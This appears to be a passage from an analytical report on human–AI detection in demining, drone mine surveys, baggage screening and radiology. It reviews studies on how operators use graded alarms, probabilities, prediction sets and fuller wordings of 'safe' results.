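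Whether that is better depends on whether people use the land before it is cleared. If families already farm the two fields not yet cleared, removing 19 mines probably saves more lives. If they keep out until a team declares the land safe, the mine left behind is the one most likely to kill somebody.

Doheny and colleagues point out that their test was unusually hard, with 15 types of mine, and that operators learn to recognise clutter with practice. They say the detector could find every mine and still reject much of the scrap if it had to find only the types present locally. That supports letting operators dismiss signals where surveyors know exactly which mines an army laid, but the argument fails if even one unexpected type is present. The saving from rejecting scrap also varies with the soil, as explained earlier.

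Digging at every signal from the dual-sensor detector avoids the problem. The experienced operators would then have found 99.7 per cent of the mines, far more than the metal detector did, and dug up slightly fewer pieces of scrap. This loses nearly all of the time saved, but it uses the radar to find mines that a metal detector misses, which is the use with the strongest evidence.

### AI and drone photographs of minefields

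Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* describes how the charity Norwegian People's Aid surveys land in Ukraine that may hold mines. Its teams photograph the land with drones, and an AI service called SpotlightAI helps them search the pictures. The software proposes the locations of mines and other ordnance lying on the surface. A person confirms each point, marks it as suspect or removes it. The team uses the confirmed points, along with interviews and other evidence, to draw the boundary of a hazardous area for deminers to clear.

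Over a year from March 2024, the charity used the AI on 13.4 per cent of its survey sites, and these contained 76.4 per cent of the hazardous area the charity identified. Htut takes this as a sign that the AI contributes disproportionately. The share may also be high because teams used the AI where they already expected mines. The AI figures include some areas twice because a clearance team photographed them again, and in September 2024 the AI total exceeded the charity's total for all surveys that month.

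Htut also compared two survey teams, one with the AI and one without, over six weeks in 2025. Each spent about 325 person-hours and found two hazardous areas.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Villages or sites covered | 4 | 11 |
| Land covered, square metres | 800,400 | 1,090,000 |
| Hazardous area identified, square metres | 39,072 | 18,655 |
| Hazardous share of the land | 4.88% | 1.71% |
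| Drone flying, person-hours | 27 | 13.5 |
| Analysing drone images, person-hours | 46 | 44.5 |

Htut concludes from the hazardous shares that the team with AI was 2.85 times as accurate. But the teams surveyed different villages, and one may simply have had more mines. Marking a larger area as hazardous also doesn't make a survey more accurate. In the same report, Htut praises good evidence for letting surveyors draw "tighter" boundaries, which make the area smaller. The comparison does suggest that the AI saved time, since the team that used it flew twice as long but took hardly any longer to analyse the pictures. This evidence is also weak, because each team surveyed only two areas.

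Neither part of the report measures how many mines the AI missed, which would take a seeded test, where targets are planted in known positions. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) compared nine kinds of sensor on a seeded field. Colour photographs revealed 94.8 per cent of the surface targets, but only 45.4 per cent of targets were distinctive enough to identify. For buried plastic ordnance, hand-held metal detectors and magnetometers found fewer than 10 per cent, radar on a cart 55.6 per cent and radar on a drone 18.2 per cent.

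*Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems*, by Crowther and Shepel, reports that teams did worse in a trial the UN Development Programme ran in Ukraine in May 2024. Seven organisations searched for 33 items in two areas, though bans on flying, bad weather and faulty equipment kept four organisations out of the larger area. The two best teams each found just over 55 per cent. One used only cameras and found 78 per cent of the surface items, while the other added a magnetometer and found 67 per cent of the buried ones in the more heavily mined area. No system reliably found buried plastic mines. These figures may overstate the technology's performance, because the organisers had buried the items only the day before and the freshly dug soil probably revealed some of them.

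GICHD's report on its 2025 innovation conference describes an AI system in Cambodia that uses roads, rivers, population and past finds to predict where mines are likely. Its predictions agree with more than 90 per cent of real mine locations. That figure means little without the share of land that the system marks as low-risk, because a map that marked the whole country as high-risk would agree with every mine location.

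### Gasser's objection

Gasser, who has worked on demining technology since the 1990s, argues in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?* that demining organisations should reject AI for finding individual mines until extensive research proves it reliable beyond reasonable doubt. He accepts that drones with AI can spot a few types of mine on the surface more than 95 per cent of the time, but he calls extending that to buried mines, unknown types and varied ground a "monumental task".

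He also argues that an AI system leaves no audit trail when it makes an error, so nobody can be sure how to prevent the same mistake again. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so a buyer cannot judge which mines the system has learned to recognise. The law on liability is unsettled, he adds, and a fatal failure could turn deminers against AI for work it already does well, such as translation, reporting and preparing safety lessons for children.

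Gasser's weakest argument is that large language models give convincing but false answers between 3 and 16 per cent of the time. Those figures are poor evidence of how often software that looks for mines in photographs makes errors, which a tester can count directly on a seeded field. He also says people already detect mines to a very high standard. That is true of much manual clearance, but the deminers in Thailand missed 71 per cent of one class of mine with their usual equipment. A new method should have to beat deminers' actual performance on the local mines, which may be well short of perfect.

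Htut does not mention Gasser, but the charity's procedure suggests a reply. The AI only proposes points, a person checks each one, and deminers still search the hazardous area by the usual methods. An AI used like this can find mines that surveyors would have overlooked, and its false alarms do little harm, because a person can remove them on the screen. Crowther and Shepel likewise expect AI to speed up the analysis while human experts make the final review.

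This answers Gasser when the AI marks a possible mine, but not when it marks nothing. Before the charity had the software, its staff went through the images frame by frame. Htut describes a person reviewing the points that the AI marks, but doesn't mention anyone searching the images in which it marks none. If nobody does, the decision that those images show no mines in effect rests on the AI alone.

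When surveyors find no evidence of explosives in a village, it is put forward for removal from Ukraine's national database of suspected sites. Interviews and records provide some protection, but they may not reveal a mine that no villager has seen. Before an authority accepts a lack of AI detections as evidence that land is safe, it should require a seeded test with the local types of mine, in the local vegetation and after the soil has settled. Results for buried mines are so poor so far that a photograph without detections should be treated as almost no evidence of safety.

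## How to show uncertainty to an operator

A map can say "no mines found" either because software marked nothing in a drone photograph or because deminers dug up the whole field and found nothing. The software's result is much weaker evidence of safety, but a yes/no display shows both results the same way.

Suppose software classifies a bag as probably harmless, and 2 in 9 of the bags it classifies this way hold a weapon. A display could show the result in at least eight ways.

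| Format | What the screener sees | What it allows that a yes/no alarm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no alarm | "Safe" | – |
| Graded alarm | "Possible safe" | Treating doubtful bags differently from clear ones |
| Numerical score | 31 out of 100 | Ranking bags when there is time to search only some |
| Probability | 22% | Comparing the risk with the level at which a search is worthwhile |
| Natural frequency | 2 in 9 such bags hold a threat | The same, in a form the screener can check against past bags |
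| Set of possible labels | "Harmless or knife" | Looking for a particular object |
| Map of doubtful regions | Shading over the area behind a laptop | Turning the bag and scanning that area again |
| Abstention | "Cannot tell" | Sending the bag to another check |

The extra detail is useful only if it changes what the operator does. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms should search any bag with a risk above 1 in 1,001. She would search a bag whether its risk was 40 or 80 per cent, so she doesn't need to know which it is. But it helps her to know whether the risk is 1 in 150 or 1 in 2,400, because she should search the bag only in the first case.

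### Graded alarms at a simulated metro checkpoint

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) tested three alarm formats on 18 graduate students, who searched X-ray images of bags for guns, knives, scissors and cutters. They had nine seconds for each image and advice from simulated software that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the student. Each student checked 100 images in each format. The yes/no alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. In the third format, called automated decision, the software hid the images it classified as safe and the student checked only the rest.

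Thirty images in 100 contained a forbidden item. The table gives Zhou's expected counts for the graded alarm at 90 per cent reliability. The last column uses the earlier prevalence formula to show what the same messages would mean at a checkpoint where 1 bag in 100 holds a threat.

| Message | Bags with a threat | Bags without | Share with a threat | Threats per 10,000 such bags at 1% prevalence |
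|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 89% | 1,586 |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 43% | 174 |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 22% | 67 |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 1.8% | 4 |

A "possible safe" bag is more than twelve times as likely to hold a threat as a "safe" one (2 in 9 against 1 in 57), but the labels don't convey how large the difference is. A "possible safe" bag is also only a little less likely to hold a threat than an unscanned bag, since 30 per cent of all the bags held one.

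The gap is sixteenfold at 1 per cent prevalence, and it matters more. With a cost ratio of 1,000, a search is worthwhile above about 10 threats per 10,000 bags, so the screener should search "possible safe" bags and pass only "safe" ones. A screener who took "possible safe" literally would pass those bags too. Searching them would add about ten searches per 100 bags and raise the share of threats searched from 90 to 97 per cent.

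The risk that a bag labelled "safe" contains a threat also varies with the software's reliability and alarm format. At 70 per cent reliability, 2 of the 23 bags labelled "safe" contain threats, compared with 2 of 42 at 80 per cent and 1 of 57 at 90 per cent. With the yes/no alarm at 90 per cent, the figure is 3 of 66, although Zhou describes "safe" as conveying the same information in both formats.

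With the yes/no alarm, the students' d′ rose with the software's reliability, and at 90 per cent reliability it was about 11 per cent above the software's own 2.56. With the graded alarm, d′ was highest at 80 per cent reliability and fell to 1.87 at 90 per cent, which was significantly lower than with the yes/no alarm and also lower than the software's own score. The two formats did not differ significantly at 70 and 80 per cent reliability. Zhou suggests that the extra messages confuse people when the software is nearly always right, and recommends graded alarms for less reliable machines and yes/no alarms for more reliable ones.

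Six people per group are too few to support that recommendation. The gap at 90 per cent was about one unit of d′, and if one of the six students had misunderstood the labels and scored zero with the graded alarm, that alone could account for nearly half the gap. A test on six people also usually detects only very large differences, so graded alarms may have helped, done harm or made no difference at 70 per cent. The case for using them at 70 per cent comes from trust ratings and interviews, and most of the differences in the ratings were not significant either.

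Zhou acknowledges the small sample, the use of students and the unrealistic prevalence. Zhou also left out three of the 21 students recruited but explains only one exclusion, that of a student who was less accurate than the software. That reason is questionable in a study of whether people do worse than the software. Zhou reports d′ without miss rates, so the results do not show whether the graded alarm let more weapons through or caused more needless stops.

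### Why earlier experiments favoured graded alarms

Graded alarms did better in a simulated chemical plant. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk asked 44 students to decide which containers of product to repair while also doing arithmetic. The students could not inspect the containers, so they relied only on the alarm. Each of the three alarms tested flagged 68 of every 100 containers, and about 29 of those 68 were faulty.

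| Alarm and message | Share of messages that were true | Containers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| One warning level: red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| One warning level: yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Two warning levels: red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two warning levels: amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Two warning levels: yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with the graded alarms, but only because they repaired fewer intact containers. The number of faulty containers they missed did not change significantly. With two warning levels, they treated yellow almost like green.

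In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) then tested another 60 students, some of whom used a stricter yes/no alarm. It sounded only when the alarm with two warning levels would have shown red or amber, so it flagged about 23 of the 30 faulty containers. Its users almost always followed it, and they missed fewer faults than the users of any other alarm, including a lenient yes/no alarm that had flagged nearly every fault. The experiment measured in people the same reversal that the invented example of a lower threshold illustrated.

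The payment scheme explains much of the result. Students lost two points for a wrong decision, whether it was a miss or a false alarm, which makes the cost ratio 1 and the alarm level 50 per cent. They were therefore right to ignore alarms that were true 43 per cent of the time and to act on the stricter alarm, which was true 69 per cent of the time. If a miss had been 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, they should have acted even on yellow warnings, and treating yellow as green would have been their worst mistake.

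Training may explain why graded alarms helped here but not in Zhou's experiment. The chemical-plant students practised on 100 containers with feedback and then learned how often each message was true. Zhou's students practised on ten images and received the software's overall reliability and an explanation of the messages in words. People may need to know how much risk each alarm level represents before they can use it, but neither team varied the training to test this.

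Results from other settings are mixed. Colcombe ran four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby aircraft and found that graded alerts did not offset the harm a low threshold did to people's other tasks. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* concluded that a fairly high false alarm rate was justified because misses had serious consequences, but did not settle whether graded alerts help.

The closest thing to a meta-analysis is Rajabiyazdi's work on transparency, a broader category that includes showing how a machine reached its advice. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. A review by DST Group, an Australian defence research agency, describes one study in which people trusted a machine more only when it displayed its uncertainty, and another in which displaying uncertainty did not increase their trust.

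### Scores and probabilities

A score or probability can show more levels of risk than a graded alarm. A calibrated probability also lets the operator apply her own cost ratio, if the display shows enough decimal places. A display that rounds to whole percentages shows 0% for a risk of 1 in 250, which is four times the alarm threshold at a cost ratio of 1,000.

The exact format in which an aid shows its uncertainty has made little difference in the laboratory. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) asked people whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, and gave them an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. Different groups saw the strength of the aid's evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating or a verbal expression. All the groups did about equally well, and far worse than they would have by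 combining the aid's evidence with their own optimally. People do use such aids, though. Aids that were right 85 or 96 per cent of the time improved discrimination in Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*.

Displayed confidence can change people's behaviour without improving their decisions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for a series of missions, using software whose advice was right 75 per cent of the time. About half also saw whether the software was "highly" confident (90 per cent) or "somewhat" confident (60 per cent). These students did no better overall than the others. When confidence was low, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, took longer and found the work harder. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished right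 advice from wrong, did not change significantly.

Someone with no other information should still follow advice that is right 60 per cent of the time, so the label could help only students who responded to it by checking the advice effectively. The paper contrasts this with a 2006 study in which displayed confidence did reduce automation bias among pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 per cent of the time and high-confidence advice 89 per cent, so pilots could do better simply by rejecting the low-confidence advice.

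Another obstacle is that the same cases are often hard for both people and machines. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted more high-confidence recommendations but made no better decisions, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. The paper also reports that hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate, and that the accuracy they had observed influenced whether they accepted advice more than the stated confidence did.

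In the 2024 experiment, students had a higher d′ and decided faster when they could see how the software had reached its advice, including which factors it had considered. But the gain came from accepting more of the correct advice. Disappointingly for a task in which people must catch the machine's misses, the students were no better at rejecting wrong advice, even though the display let them see when the software had left something out.

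### Natural frequencies

People easily confuse a detector's detection rate with its positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are true. Counts make the difference clear. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport where 1 bag in 100 holds a threat and a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of threats and 95 per cent of harmless bags. Of 10,000 bags, it flags 95 that hold a threat and 495 that do not, so only about one alarm in six is true.

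Du and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people reasoned more accurately with counts like these, known as natural frequencies, than with probabilities. Their own experiment used only percentages, and they leave natural frequencies to future work. Sixty students steered simulated drones while looking for people in photographs with the help of an automatic detector. One group was told the detector's predictive values, another its hit and correct-clearance rates, and a third its overall success rate.

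The groups found threats about equally accurately but differed in how often they checked the photographs when there was no alarm. With the less reliable detector, students who knew the predictive values left 84 per cent of these cases unchecked, compared with 47 per cent for those who knew the overall success rate and 38 per cent for those who knew the hit and correct-clearance rates. The last group steered worst, because students could not steer while checking the photographs.

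The detector missed a threat in two of its 26 "clear" results, or 1 in 13, giving a negative predictive value of 92 per cent. Du and colleagues therefore call the first group's behaviour close to optimal, but leaving 92 per cent of "clear" results unchecked is probability matching, which is not the best policy for most trade-offs between misses and needless checks. Anyone who thought a miss was worse than 12 needless checks should have checked all 26. An operator may feel reassured by a display that reads "92 per cent safe" but act on the same risk if it reads "1 in 13 holds a threat".

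A frequency is also correct only for a particular prevalence. If 1 bag in 100 holds a threat, Zhou's "2 in 9" becomes about 1 in 150, and screeners would soon stop trusting a display that still showed "2 in 9". When several risks are small, giving them the same denominator makes them easier to compare, as in the column of threats per 10,000 bags. Nobody knows the prevalence of bombs in luggage well enough to give a reliable figure, so the display could instead show an instruction such as "search this bag". Screeners could see results from planted bombs during training.

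### Sets of possible labels

The conformal prediction sets described earlier list the labels that a classifier has not ruled out. They are more informative when there are more than two labels. For example, a set could show a deminer that a signal may come from a nail, a cartridge case or a particular type of mine, which helps her decide how to dig.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with fixed lists of three labels that were about equally likely to contain the right answer. Participants classified photographed objects, emotions in online comments and names in sentences. They were significantly more accurate with the conformal sets in all three tasks, although a list did not always make them faster than people without help. The conformal sets averaged only 1.7 to 2.5 labels, so they may have helped partly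 because they were shorter, and not only because their length indicated how uncertain the classifier was.

Longer prediction sets are harder to use. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each, with 1,000 labels to choose from. Each person saw either no predictions, the classifier's best guess with its score, its ten best guesses with scores, or a conformal set. Many of the images had been distorted by blur, snow or frost unlike anything in the calibration data.

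| Correct answers | No help | Best guess | Ten best guesses | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Hard distorted images, sets of about 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard distorted images, sets of about 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy distorted images the order was reversed. People shown the best guess were correct 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for people shown the set. People sometimes failed to choose the right label even when the set contained it. On undistorted images, this accounted for 60 per cent of the wrong answers from people with conformal sets.

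A prediction set doesn't show how likely each label is, which matters to someone deciding whether to dig. A set containing "nail" and "mine" may describe a signal that almost certainly comes from a mine or one that very probably comes from a nail. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it is unclear how a person should best use prediction sets. Where a miss is lethal, the sensible rule is to dig whenever the set contains any mine label. A set without one doesn't prove that the ground is safe, because the guarantee allows some sets to leave out the true label.

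### Maps of doubt and "cannot tell"

Most maps that AI systems show to radiologists mark areas that look suspicious, not areas where the system is uncertain. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists who read chest X-rays said that they most needed heatmaps and confidence levels, though one cared mainly about the heatmap and only a little about the confidence level. Experiments on heatmaps have given mixed results, as the studies of planted errors showed. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit, but it tested only four radiologists. They classified 200 lesions in images already cropped around each lesion, so the study could not test whether such aids help people find a lesion the software has missed.

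A map of doubtful regions would instead mark areas the machine could not image clearly, such as dense breast tissue, ground under bushes or the part of a bag behind a laptop. A screener who wants a second look could then turn the bag and rescan only the marked part, rather than repeat the whole search as she must with a yes/no alarm. None of these studies tested this kind of map, so its benefit is plausible but unproven.

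"Cannot tell" goes further and withholds the machine's answer. Airports already use a version of it when they send bags that the scanner cannot read straight to a hand search. The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding could help on the hard distorted images with the largest sets, where people got 52 per cent right without help but only 30 per cent with ten suggestions. But where the sets averaged 30 labels, people with a set did nearly twice as well as people without help. An automatic rule that withheld every uncertain answer would have lost that gain.

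Zhou's "possible safe" bags would suit a "cannot tell" message, because the scan had hardly changed the probability of a threat. The message should come with a fixed next step, such as a second scan or a hand search. Otherwise a busy screener may treat "cannot tell" as "nothing found".

### What a "safe" result should say

An alarm leads someone to look again, but a "safe" result usually ends the search, so the uncertainty of a "safe" result is the most important to show and the easiest to leave out. In Zhou's experiment, students with the most reliable software gave their highest trust ratings to the format that hid "safe" images, though only one of the five ratings differed significantly between formats. That format would have hidden 3 of every 30 threats from them.

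Part of the problem is that "safe" combines two claims, that somebody searched and that the search would have found any danger. A fuller result would include what the search covered as well as what it found.

| Task | Short result | Fuller result |
|---|---|---|
| Demining | "Cleared" | "Searched to 13 cm with a metal detector and all metal removed. Not searched below 13 cm or for mines without metal." |
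| Drone survey | "No mines found" | "No mines seen on the surface. Bushes hid 15% of the ground. The camera cannot show buried mines." |
| Baggage | "Safe" | "No listed explosive found. The X-rays did not pass through the laptop. The software does not look for knives." |
| Mammography | "Low risk" | "No marks. In local tests on breasts of this density, the software marked 44 of 50 known cancers." |

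A farmer who knows the search depth can see that land suitable for grazing may not be safe to plough to 25 centimetres. The next demining team needs to know which sensor was used to judge whether a second search with radar or dogs would add anything. Maps should also distinguish ground that nobody has searched from ground where a search found nothing.

The fuller versions of a "safe" result give readers information they need to make a decision, but the experiments described here did not compare wordings. People may stop reading a warning that appears on every result. Limits that apply to all items, such as the depth a detector can reach, could therefore appear once, at the start of a shift or on the cover of a clearance report. Individual results would then include only the exceptions, such as the unreadable laptop or the ground hidden by bushes.

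An error rate averaged over all targets can mislead as badly as the word "safe". In the Thai trial, the local metal detector's average detection rate of 76 per cent combined 29 per cent for low-metal anti-tank mines with 97 per cent for the rest. In a field of ten mines, an official using the average would expect the detector to miss two or three. It would miss three or four if half the mines were the low-metal type, and probably none if all were other types. The official needs the rate for each type and a survey of which types armies laid in the area.

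Detection rates for a single mine type often come from small tests, so the display should give the counts. "Found 10 of 10 planted mines" and "found 300 of 300" are both 100 per cent, but the second is much stronger evidence. The tests should also be local and recent.

### Showing the output after the operator has decided

Many designers ask the operator for a judgement before showing the machine's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered hard questions alone, then saw an AI's answer and finally its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0 per cent alone, 49.8 per cent with the answer and 48.8 per cent once they had also seen the explanation, although their confidence increased. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so they would probably have been much more accurate if they had copied its answers.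 Judging from the reported statistics, there were only about 27 participants. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment cannot show whether doing so made them more or less willing to take good advice.

The Milan experiment on mammography compared the two orders and found little difference, perhaps because the radiologists could revise their first judgement. Where a miss is lethal, an organisation could use the software's output to add alarms but not to cancel them. An operator who noticed something suspicious would then have to follow it up even if the software marked nothing. This would prevent her from dismissing a correct alarm because of the software's output, but it would produce more false alarms. It would also not help if she searched less carefully because she knew that the software would process the same material.

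Radiologists may already tend to add nodules and raise cancer estimates after seeing an AI's findings. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, radiologists assessed lung scans and then saw an AI's findings. They changed the nodules they had recorded in 27 of 140 assessments, adding nodules in 23 of them. They changed the estimated probability of cancer in 32 assessments, raising it in 24. The type of AI output made no significant difference. These counts do not show how many of the changes were correct.

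An operator's confidence is also a better indicator of whether she is right before she sees the software's output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* asked dental students, dentists and dental radiologists to assess early tooth decay. With AI, they became more confident whether they were right or wrong, and among students and general dentists the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank. A clinic that sends low-confidence cases to a second reader should therefore record confidence before showing the software's output.

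Showing uncertainty can slow an operator's decisions. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, students decided more slowly when the software's confidence was low. People in the image-labelling experiment took slightly longer with ten suggestions or a conformal set than with one suggestion or none. Zhou found no significant differences in response time, but the study had so few students that it could easily have missed one.

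A screener who spends nine seconds on each bag can check 400 an hour. If a more detailed display adds two seconds to every bag, she can check 327. If 1 bag in 100 held a threat, Zhou's most reliable software would show the message "safe" for about 79 per cent of bags. If the display showed the extra detail only for the others, she could check about 382 an hour.
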